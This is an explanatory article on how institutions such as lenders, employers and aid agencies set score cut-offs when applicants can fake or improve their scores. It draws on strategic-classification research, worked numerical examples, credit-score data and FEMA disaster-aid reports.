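# Choosing a cut-off score when applicants respond to it

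## Scores, cut-offs and the two kinds of error

A cut-off is the lowest score at which an institution accepts an applicant. Lenders set cut-offs on credit scores, universities on entrance tests and employers on screening exams, and some aid agencies score households by estimated need and help those above a line. The score is an imperfect proxy for something nobody can observe when the decision is made, such as whether a borrower will repay. As a result, the institution accepts some people it would rather have rejected and rejects some it would rather have accepted.

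Choosing a cut-off is harder when applicants know it, because those who fall just short have a reason to raise their scores. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 2010s under the name strategic classification. Much of their debate is about whether to set the cut-off as if nobody would respond to it or to raise it in anticipation, and if so, by how much.

### The four outcomes

Here, a good applicant is one the institution would want to accept if it knew the truth about them, and a bad applicant is one it would not. The institution is right when it accepts a good applicant (a true positive) or rejects a bad one (a true negative). Accepting a bad applicant is a false positive, and rejecting a good one is a false negative. A lender learns of its false positives when those borrowers default, but it rarely learns of its false negatives because, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of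 Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out, nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have turned out.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, distinguish the true chance of an outcome, given everything visible about a person, from the score, which only approximates that chance. The score need not be a probability and may be as crude as a ranking from 1 to 10. The institution picks a cut-off and accepts everyone who scores at or above it.

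Raising the cut-off by one point changes the decision only for applicants whose scores fall between the old cut-off and the new one. The institution now rejects these applicants, which avoids a false positive for each bad one and creates a false negative for each good one. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) expresses the fall in false positives as the number of people at the cut-off times the share of them who are bad, and the rise in false negatives as the same number times the share who are good. Moving the cut-off therefore reduces one error and increases the other, unless the applicants affected are all good or all bad.

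### The ordinary cut-off

Where to stop depends on what each error costs. Write cFP for the cost of a false positive and cFN for the cost of a false negative, and take one applicant whose chance of being good is p. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × cFN. Accepting is at least as cheap as rejecting when

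p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the institution should accept anyone who is at least as likely to be good as bad. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, make this assumption throughout, and so start from a cut-off of one half. *Fairness On The Ground* gives an example where the errors are unequal: a doctor is deciding whom to treat for cancer, and missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The formula gives a cut-off of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Among eight patients with a 25% risk, treating everyone means six unnecessary treatments, while treating no one misses two cancers, which count as eight, so the doctor should treat. Among patients with a 16% risk, the doctor would give about five unnecessary treatments for each cancer caught, which counts as only four, so the doctor should not treat.

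The costs are easy to miscount. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) criticizes the cost table published with a data set on German loan applicants. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and zero to a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. Relative to making no loan, a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 5 and a refusal is worth zero. This correction does not change the cut-off, which depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same applicant. Under either set of costs, that difference is 5 for a bad applicant and 1 for a good one, so the lender should accept people whose chance of repaying is at least 5/6, about 83%.

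That is close to a figure from actual lending. American lenders have commonly used a credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850, as the cut-off for prime-rate loans. In the sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 used in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), people with a score of 620 had an 82% chance of avoiding default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. If 620 is the right cut-off for a lender, that lender must regard a false positive as about 4.6 times (82/18) as costly as a false negative. But this ratio depends heavily on which defaults are counted. At the same score, only about 2% of individual new loans went into default, so if a bad applicant is one who defaults on the new loan, the ratio is closer to 49.

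The formula sets a minimum chance of being good, which translates into a minimum score only if a higher score means a higher chance. Valdrighi and colleagues explicitly assume this. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) states the condition in terms of how often each score occurs. The higher the score, the more common it must be among good applicants relative to bad ones. Credit scores appear to meet this condition, since Milli and colleagues found that the chance of repayment rose with the score across their data. The condition would fail on a test where the very top marks came mainly from people who had bought the answers, and no single cut-off on that test could separate the applicants worth accepting from the rest.

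Where the condition holds, the best cut-off does not depend on how many applicants have each score, because the institution can make the comparison one applicant at a time, which is how Valdrighi and colleagues prove the result. A lender that attracts twice as many low scorers will refuse more people, but it has no reason to change the cut-off as long as applicants with a given score are as likely to repay as before. That likelihood can change when the base rate does, meaning the share of applicants who are good before anyone sees a score. If good and bad applicants each score as they did before, but bad ones make up a larger share, the chance of repayment falls at every score and the cut-off has to rise. Elkan gives a formula for the size of the fall.

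The cut-off that this reasoning picks out is the ordinary cut-off: the best one if no applicant responds to it.

### A worked example

In a simple example, 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, ten to each point. The chance that an applicant is good is zero below 40, rises in a straight line between 40 and 60, and is 100% above 60. It is 25% at a score of 45, 50% at 50 and 75% at 55. All 400 applicants above 60 and half of the 200 between 40 and 60 are good, which makes 500 good applicants and a base rate of 50%.

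If the two kinds of error cost the same, the ordinary cut-off is 50. The 100 applicants between 50 and 60 have an average 75% chance of being good, so the institution accepts 25 bad applicants among them. The 100 between 40 and 50 have an average 25% chance, so it rejects 25 good ones. Higher cut-offs give the following results, still assuming that no applicants respond to the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Accepted | False positives | False negatives |
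|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| 60 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 | 300 | 0 | 200 |

A cut-off of 50 is best because moving it one point in either direction adds errors. Raising it to 51 turns away ten more people, of whom on average 4.75 are bad and 5.25 are good, so the total number of errors rises by 0.5. Lowering it to 49 also adds 0.5. Everyone above 60 is good, so raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 rejects another 100 good applicants and keeps out no bad ones.

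If a false negative counts three times as much as a false positive, the minimum chance falls to 1/4, the figure that *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also gives for that ratio, and the ordinary cut-off falls to 45. At that cut-off, the institution makes 56.25 false positives and 6.25 false negatives on average. Counting each false negative as three, the total is 75, compared with 100 at a cut-off of 50. If a false positive instead counts three times as much as a false negative, the minimum chance is 3/4 and the ordinary cut-off is 55.

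### When applicants respond

So far, scores have been fixed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets them change by modelling the decision as a game with two turns. The institution first publishes its rule. The applicant, knowing the rule, can then change the characteristics that feed into the score, but does so only if the change wins acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth.

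In the example, suppose each added point takes effort equal to one twentieth of the value of acceptance. No applicant will spend more effort than acceptance is worth, so none will add more than 20 points, a maximum we call the applicant's reach. Nor will anyone go past the cut-off, because the extra points would take effort without any benefit. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove the same pattern for a score built from several characteristics, each requiring a constant amount of effort per unit of change. Applicants within reach of the cut-off change whichever characteristic raises their score most for the effort and stop exactly at the cut-off, and everyone else stays where they are.

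With the cut-off at 50, an applicant who starts at 45 gives up a quarter of the value of acceptance to reach it. An applicant who starts at 31 gives up nineteen twentieths of that value and gains only slightly. An applicant who starts at 29 would have to give up more than acceptance is worth, and so does not try. The 200 applicants who start between 30 and 50 all raise their scores to exactly 50, so the institution sees a cluster of scores at 50 and none between 30 and 50.

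The reach also gives a scale for how far an institution might raise its cut-off. A lenient cut-off is at or below the ordinary one, a moderate cut-off is above it by part of the reach, and a harsh cut-off is above it by the whole reach. With equal costs, these cut-offs are 50, 60 and 70 in the example.

This picture of applicants is idealised. In practice, some find it harder than others to raise their scores, some don't try, and they may not know the rule. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, call full knowledge of the rule an unrealistic assumption in many settings, and give the example of credit-scoring companies, which keep their formulas secret. Hardt and colleagues had anticipated this objection and thought secrecy an unreliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it favours.

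### Faking and improvement

How applicants gain their points also matters. Faking means raising the score without becoming a better applicant, and it need not break any rule. Hardt and colleagues describe a school that counts the books in a pupil's home because the number predicts success. Parents then buy an attic full of unread books. Cohen and colleagues mention borrowers who open new credit cards to lower their debt relative to their credit limits, and job candidates who memorise answers to common interview questions.

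Improvement means raising the score by becoming more likely to be a good applicant. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh contrast cheating on an exam with studying for it. Both raise the mark, but only studying adds to what the student knows.

The same act can be improvement or faking. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that favours candidates who have contributed to open-source projects. Candidates who respond by contributing more are improving if the work makes them better engineers, but faking if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The data may show the same correlation in both cases, so the company has to know what causes what. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average true quality of applicants after they respond to the rule, minus what it would have been without the rule. If the difference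 is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they count the response as gaming, their word for faking.

An applicant who raises a score from 45 to 50 by faking still has a 25% chance of being good. In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, an applicant who does so by improving gains the same 50% chance as people who scored 50 all along. This is why the best cut-off when applicants improve is never higher than the best one when they fake.

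### Who moves first

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the institution moves first and commits to a cut-off. Commitment means that it announces the cut-off and keeps to it after applicants have responded. This can be hard, because once applicants have spent their effort, the institution may find that a different cut-off would suit it better. That is the after-the-fact best cut-off, and an institution known to switch to it has not really committed to the one it announced.

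Whether an institution leads may depend more on how quickly it updates its rule than on whether it announces it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, call a decision-maker proactive if it updates its rule more slowly than people adapt to it, and reactive if it updates faster. A spam filter that stays in place for months is proactive, and spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. If the filter's owner retrains it every few hours while spammers change their messages once a week, later versions of the filter will judge most of their mail, so they do better to plan for those versions. This in effect makes the spammers the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the platform's pricing software would detect a shortage, and returned to work once fares had risen.

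## The case for a harsh cut-off

Suppose an institution knows that applicants can fake up to 20 points. A score of 50 is then less informative, because the applicant's honest score may be as low as 30. Supporters of a harsh cut-off would correct for this by raising the cut-off from 50 to 70. Applicants who would have passed honestly at 50 can still reach 70, but no one else can.

Hardt and colleagues offered this argument as an answer to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it their goal. They hoped to find published rules that would perform about as well as secret ones. An institution that can predict how applicants will respond can allow for the response in advance.

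### The game behind the argument

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the institution wants its decisions to match what was true of applicants before any faking. It moves first, by publishing a rule. To choose that rule, it works out how every applicant would respond to each rule it could publish, and picks the one that leaves the fewest errors after those responses. This is the Stackelberg solution. The approach is slightly older than its use for loans and school places. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer, who were working on spam filters in 2011, with one of the first versions.

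Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule is a cut-off when the costs of faking are what they call separable, though it need not be one otherwise. In the simplest case, every possible application has a price, and turning one into another costs the difference, or nothing if the new one is cheaper. A household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 pays for 50 more books. Applicants who need to fake will choose the cheapest application the institution accepts. The institution therefore admits everyone who can afford that application, and it would admit the same people by accepting every application that costs at least as much. This second rule is a cut-off on the price of an application, which matches a cut-off on the predictive score only if price and score rise together, as they do in the example.

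Separable costs are a strong assumption. As *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* points out, they imply that for any two applications, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. This is reasonable for books, since anyone can get rid of books, but less reasonable for two job candidates when one has high marks and no experience and the other has the reverse. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, add that when scores are noisy and people can cheat, the best rule sometimes needs two cut-offs and accepts only applicants who score between them or only those who score outside them. The case for a harsh cut-off is strongest when the institution has already decided to use one score and one cut-off, and only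 has to choose where to set it.

### Why adding the reach works

A short proof answers that question, and Shrivastava and colleagues give it in a general form. Let b be the ordinary cut-off, v the value of acceptance and k the cost of adding one point, which is the same for everyone. The reach is then r = v/k, which is 20 points in the example. The institution raises the cut-off from b to b + r.

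An applicant who starts at b + r or above passes without doing anything. One who starts at a score s between b and b + r needs b + r − s more points, which is at most r. Gaining them costs at most k × r = v, so it is worth doing, and this applicant passes too. An applicant who starts below b needs more than r points, which would cost more than v, so this applicant does nothing and fails.

The institution therefore accepts exactly the people who started at b or above, as it would have with the ordinary cut-off if nobody had responded. Faking does not change who is good, so the institution also makes the same errors about the same people. The only unsettled case is the applicant who starts at exactly b, for whom the burden of faking equals the benefit of acceptance. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that this applicant fakes, while Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite. The difference matters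 only if many people start at exactly b.

No other cut-off does better. Suppose a cut-off of c did. By the same reasoning, c accepts the same people when applicants fake as c − r does when they don't. So c − r would beat b when nobody fakes, which is impossible because b is by definition the best cut-off in that case.

Shrivastava and colleagues extend the result to scores that add up several characteristics, each with its own weight and its own cost of faking. The reach is then v times the highest ratio of weight to cost, because applicants put all their effort into the characteristic that earns the most points per unit of cost. An institution can therefore lengthen the reach by giving more weight to a characteristic that is easy to fake. But under the assumptions of the proof, an institution that already has the best weights for honest applicants can keep them, raise the cut-off and do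 as well as it would with any other weighted score.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a small example in which raising the cut-off from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy, but applicants at 50 and 51 now have to increase their scores to pass. Milli and colleagues show that the Stackelberg solution generally achieves the highest possible accuracy but places the greatest burden on good applicants.

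### The example when everyone fakes

If everyone in the example who responds does so by faking, the results are as follows.

| Cut-off | Lowest starting score accepted | Accepted | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 500 | 25 | 25 |

An institution that keeps its cut-off at 50 accepts all 500 good applicants, along with 200 bad ones. Raising the cut-off to 70 reduces the errors to 50, the same number it would have made with a cut-off of 50 if no one had faked. A cut-off of 60 halves the false positives to 100 without rejecting any good applicants, but that is still twice as many errors as at 70.

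The same reasoning applies when one type of error matters more than the other. Faking raises the best cut-off from 45 to 65 if a false negative counts three times as much as a false positive, and from 55 to 75 if a false positive counts three times as much as a false negative. In both cases, the higher cut-off produces the same errors as the lower one would have without faking.

Raising the cut-off does not reduce the amount of faking here, because 200 people raise their scores exactly to the line at each of the three cut-offs. But the number of those 200 who are good rises from 25 at a cut-off of 50 to 100 at 60 and 175 at 70.

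This also makes a harsh cut-off easier to keep to. With a cut-off of 50, the institution would see 200 people bunched at the cut-off, seven-eighths of them bad, and would want to reject them all. With a cut-off of 70, seven-eighths of the bunch are good and nobody is left between 50 and 70, so no other cut-off would do better even after applicants have responded. The institution therefore has no reason to go back on an announced cut-off of 70, at least when scores are exact.

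Shrivastava and colleagues also argue for the harsh cut-off when an institution doesn't know whether applicants will fake or improve. Under their assumptions, it never leads to more errors than the ordinary cut-off, even if everyone who responds improves. That makes it the safer of the two, although a cut-off between them may be better than either.

The full shift also appears when the institution has a third option besides accepting and rejecting. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025), it can leave doubtful cases undecided, for example by passing them to a human reviewer. Scores run from −2 to 2, and everyone at zero or above is good. If a review costs less than half as much as an error, the best score to require for acceptance is zero plus the whole reach (as long as the reach is no more than 2). Good applicants fake their way up to that score, and bad ones cannot reach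 it. If a review costs more than that, the best requirement is only half the reach. This lower requirement is partly due to how the model is set up. The undecided band must be equally wide on both sides of zero, so raising the requirement also sends more low scorers to review. An institution free to reject those people outright would have no reason to stop at half.

### Allowing no false positives

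*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) considers a firm that gives candidates several tests in turn. The firm regards hiring someone unqualified as worse than missing someone qualified, so it wants to accept as many qualified candidates as it can without accepting any unqualified ones. The tests would make no errors if nobody faked, and there is a fixed limit on how much each candidate can fake across all of them combined.

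The solution is to raise the cut-off on every test by the whole budget, which Cohen and colleagues call the conservative defence. A bad candidate is one who would fail at least one test without manipulation, and even using the whole budget on that test leaves them short of the raised cut-off. Cohen and colleagues prove that, provided none of the tests is redundant, no other way of moving the cut-offs accepts more good candidates without also accepting a bad one.

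With a single test, raising the bar by the whole budget is the ordinary shift and turns away nobody good, but raising every bar this way when there are several tests does turn away good candidates. A candidate who only just qualifies on two tests of unrelated skills has to improve by the whole budget on both to pass the raised bars. This takes about 1.4 times the budget, because the model measures cost as straight-line distance. The firm therefore loses a candidate it would have wanted. It would lose more of them by giving all the tests at once, because candidates who take tests one at a time can prepare for the first, forget it and prepare for the next, which can use less of the budget than meeting every requirement together. Taking tests one at a time helps bad candidates when the bars are at their ordinary level, but only good candidates can benefit once the firm has raised them.

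Real scores contain errors even when nobody fakes, so ruling out false positives with just one test means rejecting many good applicants. In the example, some bad applicants have starting scores as high as 60, so the cut-off has to be 80. Compared with a cut-off of 70, this keeps out the last 25 bad applicants but raises the number of good ones rejected from 25 to 100. The trade-off is worst at the last step, from 79 to 80, which turns away ten people, on average 9.75 good and 0.25 bad, or 39 good applicants for each bad one. If some bad applicants turned up at every score, as some defaulters may among borrowers, the only sure way to avoid false positives would be to accept nobody.

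### When the institution misjudges the reach

The institution can add the reach to the cut-off only if it knows the reach. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) argues that assuming this knowledge makes Goodhart's law much less of a problem, because an institution that can predict every response can cancel out its effect on accuracy. In the paper's view, much of the difficulty in real policy comes from not knowing how people will respond.

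For any two different assumptions about how hard it is to fake a score, however close, there is provably some population in which a rule that is perfect under one assumption does no better than a coin toss under the other. Suppose that half of the applicants are bad and start at 49, while the other half are good and start at 51. If applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points, a cut-off of 70 separates the two groups perfectly. If they can really manage 22, every bad applicant gets in, and if they can manage only 18, every good one fails.

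That population is an extreme case. In the example, misjudging the reach slightly does much less harm. If the institution sets the cut-off at 70 and the reach turns out to be 18 or 22, it makes 52 errors instead of 50. The people it gets wrong started close to 50, where applicants are about as likely to be good as bad, so deciding them differently changes little. Misjudging the reach by more leads to more errors. With a cut-off of 70, a true reach of 10 produces 100 false negatives and no false positives, and a true reach of 30 produces 100 false positives and no false negatives.

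Hardt and colleagues also found that their method tolerated some mistakes when they tested it on 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. They deliberately gave the method a wrong cost function and varied how far spammers would go to get past the filter. It still beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when there was little gaming and the cost function was quite wrong. But the spammers' responses came from a formula, so the test covers only the kinds of mistake that the researchers built in.

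This matters less to an institution that sets a new cut-off every month, because it can watch how applicants respond and correct its estimate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider decisions such as financial regulation, where repeated trials may be too costly or impossible. They recommend listing every plausible cost of faking and choosing the rule whose worst result across the list is least bad.

The reach also has to be the same for good and bad applicants. If good applicants in the example could add only 10 points while bad ones could add 20, a cut-off of 70 would still let in 25 bad applicants but would turn away 100 good ones instead of 25.

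### When a stricter cut-off selects worse people

A high cut-off can also backfire when nobody fakes. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) proves that when scores contain random errors, a stricter cut-off can lower the average quality of the people accepted, even if the errors are as likely to help an applicant as to hurt.

Lehrer and Lagziel illustrate the result for managers with an example of 100 job applicants. By true quality, 10 deserve a C+, 40 a B−, 40 a B+ and 10 an A−. The manager's assessment is right 80% of the time, two grades too high 10% of the time and two grades too low 10%. On average, 4 of the B+ applicants receive an A, while 8 of the A− applicants receive the correct grade, 1 receives an A+ and 1 a B.

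If the manager interviews everyone with an A− or better, 13 people get through, and 9 of them deserve an A−. If the manager requires an A, only 5 get through, and 4 of them deserve a B+. The stricter cut-off lets in the same 4 overrated applicants and excludes 8 more who deserve an A−. If a good applicant is one who deserves an A−, false positives stay at 4 while false negatives rise from 1 to 9.

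This happens because there are so many average applicants that even a small rate of lucky errors among them gives enough people inflated grades to outnumber the few at the top. Lagziel and Lehrer show that some pattern of random error can have this effect in any group whose members differ in quality, as long as quality has an upper and a lower limit. In the most extreme case, assessments are nearly always right but, very rarely, far too high or far too low. A bar just below the highest true quality then selects almost perfectly, but a bar just above it admits only people whose assessments were far too high. Because these errors are unrelated to quality, those people are no better on average than the whole pool.

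The problem cannot arise if higher scores are always more common among better applicants relative to worse ones, the condition that justified using a single cut-off in the first place. The job example breaks this condition, because everyone graded A− really is an A− and everyone graded A is really a B+. Raising the cut-off also improves the average as long as the cut-off is below the average true quality by more than the largest possible error. Institutions that accept only a small elite are therefore the most exposed. The result is purely mathematical, and Lagziel and Lehrer have no data on how often real scores behave like this.

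The danger of a harsh cut-off depends on whether applicants respond as expected. If they do, a cut-off of 70 accepts 500 of the 1,000 applicants in the example, as many as a cut-off of 50 would if nobody responded, so it is not really stricter. If they don't, it accepts only the top 300. This doesn't lower average quality in the example, because the chance of being good never falls as the score rises. But where many of the highest scores are flukes, an institution that overestimates faking could accept fewer and worse applicants.

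## The case for a lenient cut-off

With a cut-off of 70, the institution in the example makes no more errors than it would at 50 if nobody faked. But 175 good applicants who would have passed honestly at 50 now have to fake to get in. The case for a lenient cut-off starts from the objection that the institution stays accurate by putting a burden on these applicants.

In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos reduce the problem to a lender with two possible cut-offs. Good applicants pass the medium cut-off without doing anything, but bad applicants can fake their way past it. Only good applicants can pass the high one, and only if they pay to raise their scores. If they all pay, a lender that moves from the medium cut-off to the high one keeps every good borrower and turns away every bad one. The good borrowers bear the whole cost of this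 change.

### Social burden

Milli and colleagues call this cost the social burden. For each applicant, they take the least it would cost to be accepted, which is zero for anyone who already passes. The social burden is the average of that figure over good applicants only:

social burden at cut-off c = E[least cost of reaching c | the applicant is good].

If we call the value of acceptance one prize, each added point in the example uses up a twentieth of a prize, so a good applicant who starts at 55 has to give up three quarters of a prize to reach a cut-off of 70. The totals below assume that everyone who can profitably fake does so.

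| Cut-off | Good applicants who fake | Prizes they spend | Good applicants who give up | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 60 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 70 | 175 | 79 | 25 | 0.217 |

Good and bad applicants together spend 100 prizes at each of these cut-offs, because 200 people always fake and they add 10 points on average. Bad applicants' share of that spending falls from 96 prizes at a cut-off of 50 to 21 at a cut-off of 70. Milli and colleagues leave bad applicants' spending out of the measure because they doubt that it does any good to reduce what these applicants must spend to be accepted. A loan, for example, can harm a borrower who later defaults.

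At a cut-off of 70, the 79 prizes come to 0.158 for each of the 500 good applicants, which is less than the social burden of 0.217. The difference comes from the 25 good applicants who start between 40 and 50. They give up and spend nothing, because gaining the 20 to 30 points they need would cost more than acceptance is worth. The social burden includes what they would have had to spend to reach the cut-off, so it reflects a harm that a measure of spending alone would miss.

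Milli and colleagues prefer the social burden because it doesn't depend on how applicants actually behave. The obvious alternative is to take the value of acceptance for those who get in and subtract the effort they made, but this is useful only if people respond in the way that serves them best. A weakness of the social burden is that it can assign an applicant a loss of up to one and a half prizes in the example, although nobody can lose more than the one prize that acceptance is worth. The two measures give similar answers here. By the alternative measure, good applicants are 100 prizes worse off in total with a cut-off of 70 than with one of 50, or 0.2 each. Extra effort accounts for 75 of those prizes and lost places for the other 25.

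Going below the ordinary cut-off would help good applicants very little here. At a cut-off of 40, none of them would have to fake, which would save them about 4 prizes compared with a cut-off of 50. But the institution would accept 300 bad applicants instead of 200.

### Why more accuracy means more burden

The burden rises with accuracy in other cases too. Milli and colleagues prove this on the assumptions that the two kinds of error are equally bad and that applicants respond only by faking. They also assume that imitating someone with a higher chance of being good takes more effort, while imitating someone with a lower chance takes none. As the cut-off goes up, accuracy after applicants have responded rises to a peak and then falls, possibly with level stretches. The peak is never below the ordinary cut-off, and the social burden never falls as the cut-off goes up. Any cut-off more accurate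 than the ordinary one therefore imposes a greater burden.

The proof first shows that lowering the cut-off below the ordinary one can't improve accuracy. Everyone who could reach the ordinary cut-off can also reach a lower one, and the extra people who get in are all more likely to be bad than good. An institution that wants more accuracy therefore has to raise the cut-off. Raising it never reduces anyone's cost of being accepted, and it changes accuracy only if somebody can no longer reach the cut-off. That person's cost of being accepted has gone up. Because Milli and colleagues assume that every applicant has some chance of being good, the average cost for good applicants must go up as well.

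A more sophisticated rule doesn't avoid the trade-off. As in the simplest case of Hardt and colleagues' game, any rule admits the same people as some cut-off. Here the cut-off is on an applicant's chance of being good, and meeting it is just as hard for applicants as meeting the original rule.

The theorem doesn't determine how much burden is too much. Moving from 50 to 70 in the example prevents 150 errors but adds a burden on good applicants equal to 100 prizes, so the move is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than two thirds of a prize. Milli and colleagues think that some gains in accuracy are too small to justify the added burden. They give the example of a university that stops asking for standardised test scores because the scores barely improve its admissions decisions and can cost an applicant hundreds of dollars to supply. They don't recommend ignoring faking,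 though, and expect most institutions to do best with a cut-off between the ordinary one and the harsh one.

Researchers in strategic classification usually derive the harsh cut-off by assuming that every applicant knows the rule and responds perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that, within a broad class of models of how people respond, this assumption leads to extreme rules that impose the greatest social burden. An institution that doubts the assumption therefore has a second reason to be more lenient.

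The trade-off is less strict when an institution can change the score as well as the cut-off. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) compares accuracy and burden across many models trained on real data. Burden tended to be highest for models of middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy could also impose very different burdens, although the differences were smaller among the most accurate models. A lender whose score is only moderately accurate might therefore reduce both its errors and the burden by finding a more accurate one, before it has to trade one off against the other.

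### Unequal burdens

An average can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the burden on one group's good applicants minus the burden on another's. They show that a higher cut-off widens this gap in two situations.

In the first case, the good applicants in one group tend to have lower scores. This can happen when the score reflects something unrelated to quality. An employer might count grammatical mistakes in job applications because careless candidates make more of them, but a careful candidate writing in a second language makes them too. If every point takes the same effort to gain, raising the cut-off by one point adds the same amount of effort for each good applicant below it. Each increase therefore requires more effort from the group with more of its good applicants below the cut-off.

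Suppose the example has a second group, whose good applicants all score 10 points lower than those in the first. The gap in burden between the groups is then 0.058 at a cut-off of 50, 0.15 at 60 and 0.25 at 70. At 50, every good applicant in both groups still gets in, so comparing their acceptance rates would not reveal the gap. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that accepting good applicants from each group at the same rate does not guarantee a small gap in burden.

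In the second situation, the two groups have the same scores, but one bears a larger burden for each point it gains. Milli and colleagues mention social media companies that look for influential users, where wealthy people can buy followers and others have to attract them. If one group's burden is κ times the other's for the same change, the gap between them is κ − 1 times the smaller burden. With κ = 2, the gap equals the smaller burden, so in the example it grows from 0.008 at a cut-off of 50 to 0.217 at 70.

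Whether the gap widens as the cut-off rises depends partly on how one measures the harm. If the measure is instead the value of acceptance minus the effort spent, the disadvantaged group still never does better than the other, but the gap need not grow. This is because a further rise harms people who are still trying to reach the cut-off, but not those who have already given up.

### The evidence from credit scores

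Milli and colleagues illustrate these results with the same 301,536 American credit scores that other researchers had used to study equal opportunity in lending. They convert the scores to a 0–100 scale, on which the prime-rate cut-off of 620 becomes 58. They then compare Black and white borrowers who repaid their debts.

The first of the two situations occurs in the data. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and the share below any given score was at least as large for Black borrowers as for white ones. A lender with a single cut-off would therefore leave a larger share of creditworthy Black applicants than of white ones needing to raise their scores.

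Milli and colleagues simulate the burden because the data don't record what anyone did to raise a score or how much it cost. They assume that each point costs a constant amount, try a range of amounts, and calculate the gap at every cut-off from 0 to 100. The gap always grows with the cut-off, and it grows faster when points cost more. It grows faster still when they also assume, citing the wage gap, that each point costs Black borrowers more. Given the differences in scores, the theorem already implies that the gap will grow under a constant cost per point, so the calculations illustrate the theorem but don't test whether real borrowers bear such a burden.

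The scores are also more than twenty years old. They come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which used credit records drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004. Newer data suggest that the difference persists. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among those who did not fall seriously behind on any debt in the following four years, Black people's scores averaged 71 points lower than white people's, on a scale from 300 to 850. People whose parents were in the poorest fifth scored about 76 points lower than those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

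In the same data, 61% of Black borrowers aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 fell seriously behind within four years, compared with 47% of white borrowers of the same age and score. The score therefore understates the difference in risk between the groups, even though Black borrowers who repay have lower scores than white borrowers who repay. Both can be true because the groups have different overall repayment rates. A lower cut-off for everyone would spare many creditworthy Black borrowers some effort, but it would also admit many borrowers who would later default.

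The cut-off in the case study is also out of date. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 for loans that lenders submitted through its automated system. Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025) reports that it dropped this requirement in November 2025. But Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* says the system still has a minimum standard, now based on the company's own estimate of risk. The company expects the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

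### When rejecting a good applicant is the worse mistake

For some institutions, rejecting a good applicant is worse than accepting a bad one. Milli and colleagues give the example of aid after a natural disaster. The good applicants are the people who need help, and they may be the least able to spend time or money on changing how their case looks.

American disaster aid shows how such people can miss out. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a 2026 report by the investigative office of the US Congress, describes survivors who struggled to understand the application process and the letters about their eligibility, which may have kept some of them from getting aid they were entitled to. KOAA's *No calm after the storm for families fighting for FEMA aid*, a news investigation, found that many homeowners whom the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrongly turned down had been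 caught up in its fraud screening. In these cases, applicants with a genuine need bear the burden of proving it, whether or not anyone fakes.

In March 2024, FEMA simplified some of its paperwork and stopped requiring survivors to apply for a government loan before getting certain kinds of help. GAO counts 2.88 million applications after four recent disasters, and about 1.16 million of those applications had led to aid by September 2025. The figures don't include how many of the others came from eligible people, so we can't use them to work out how common false negatives were.

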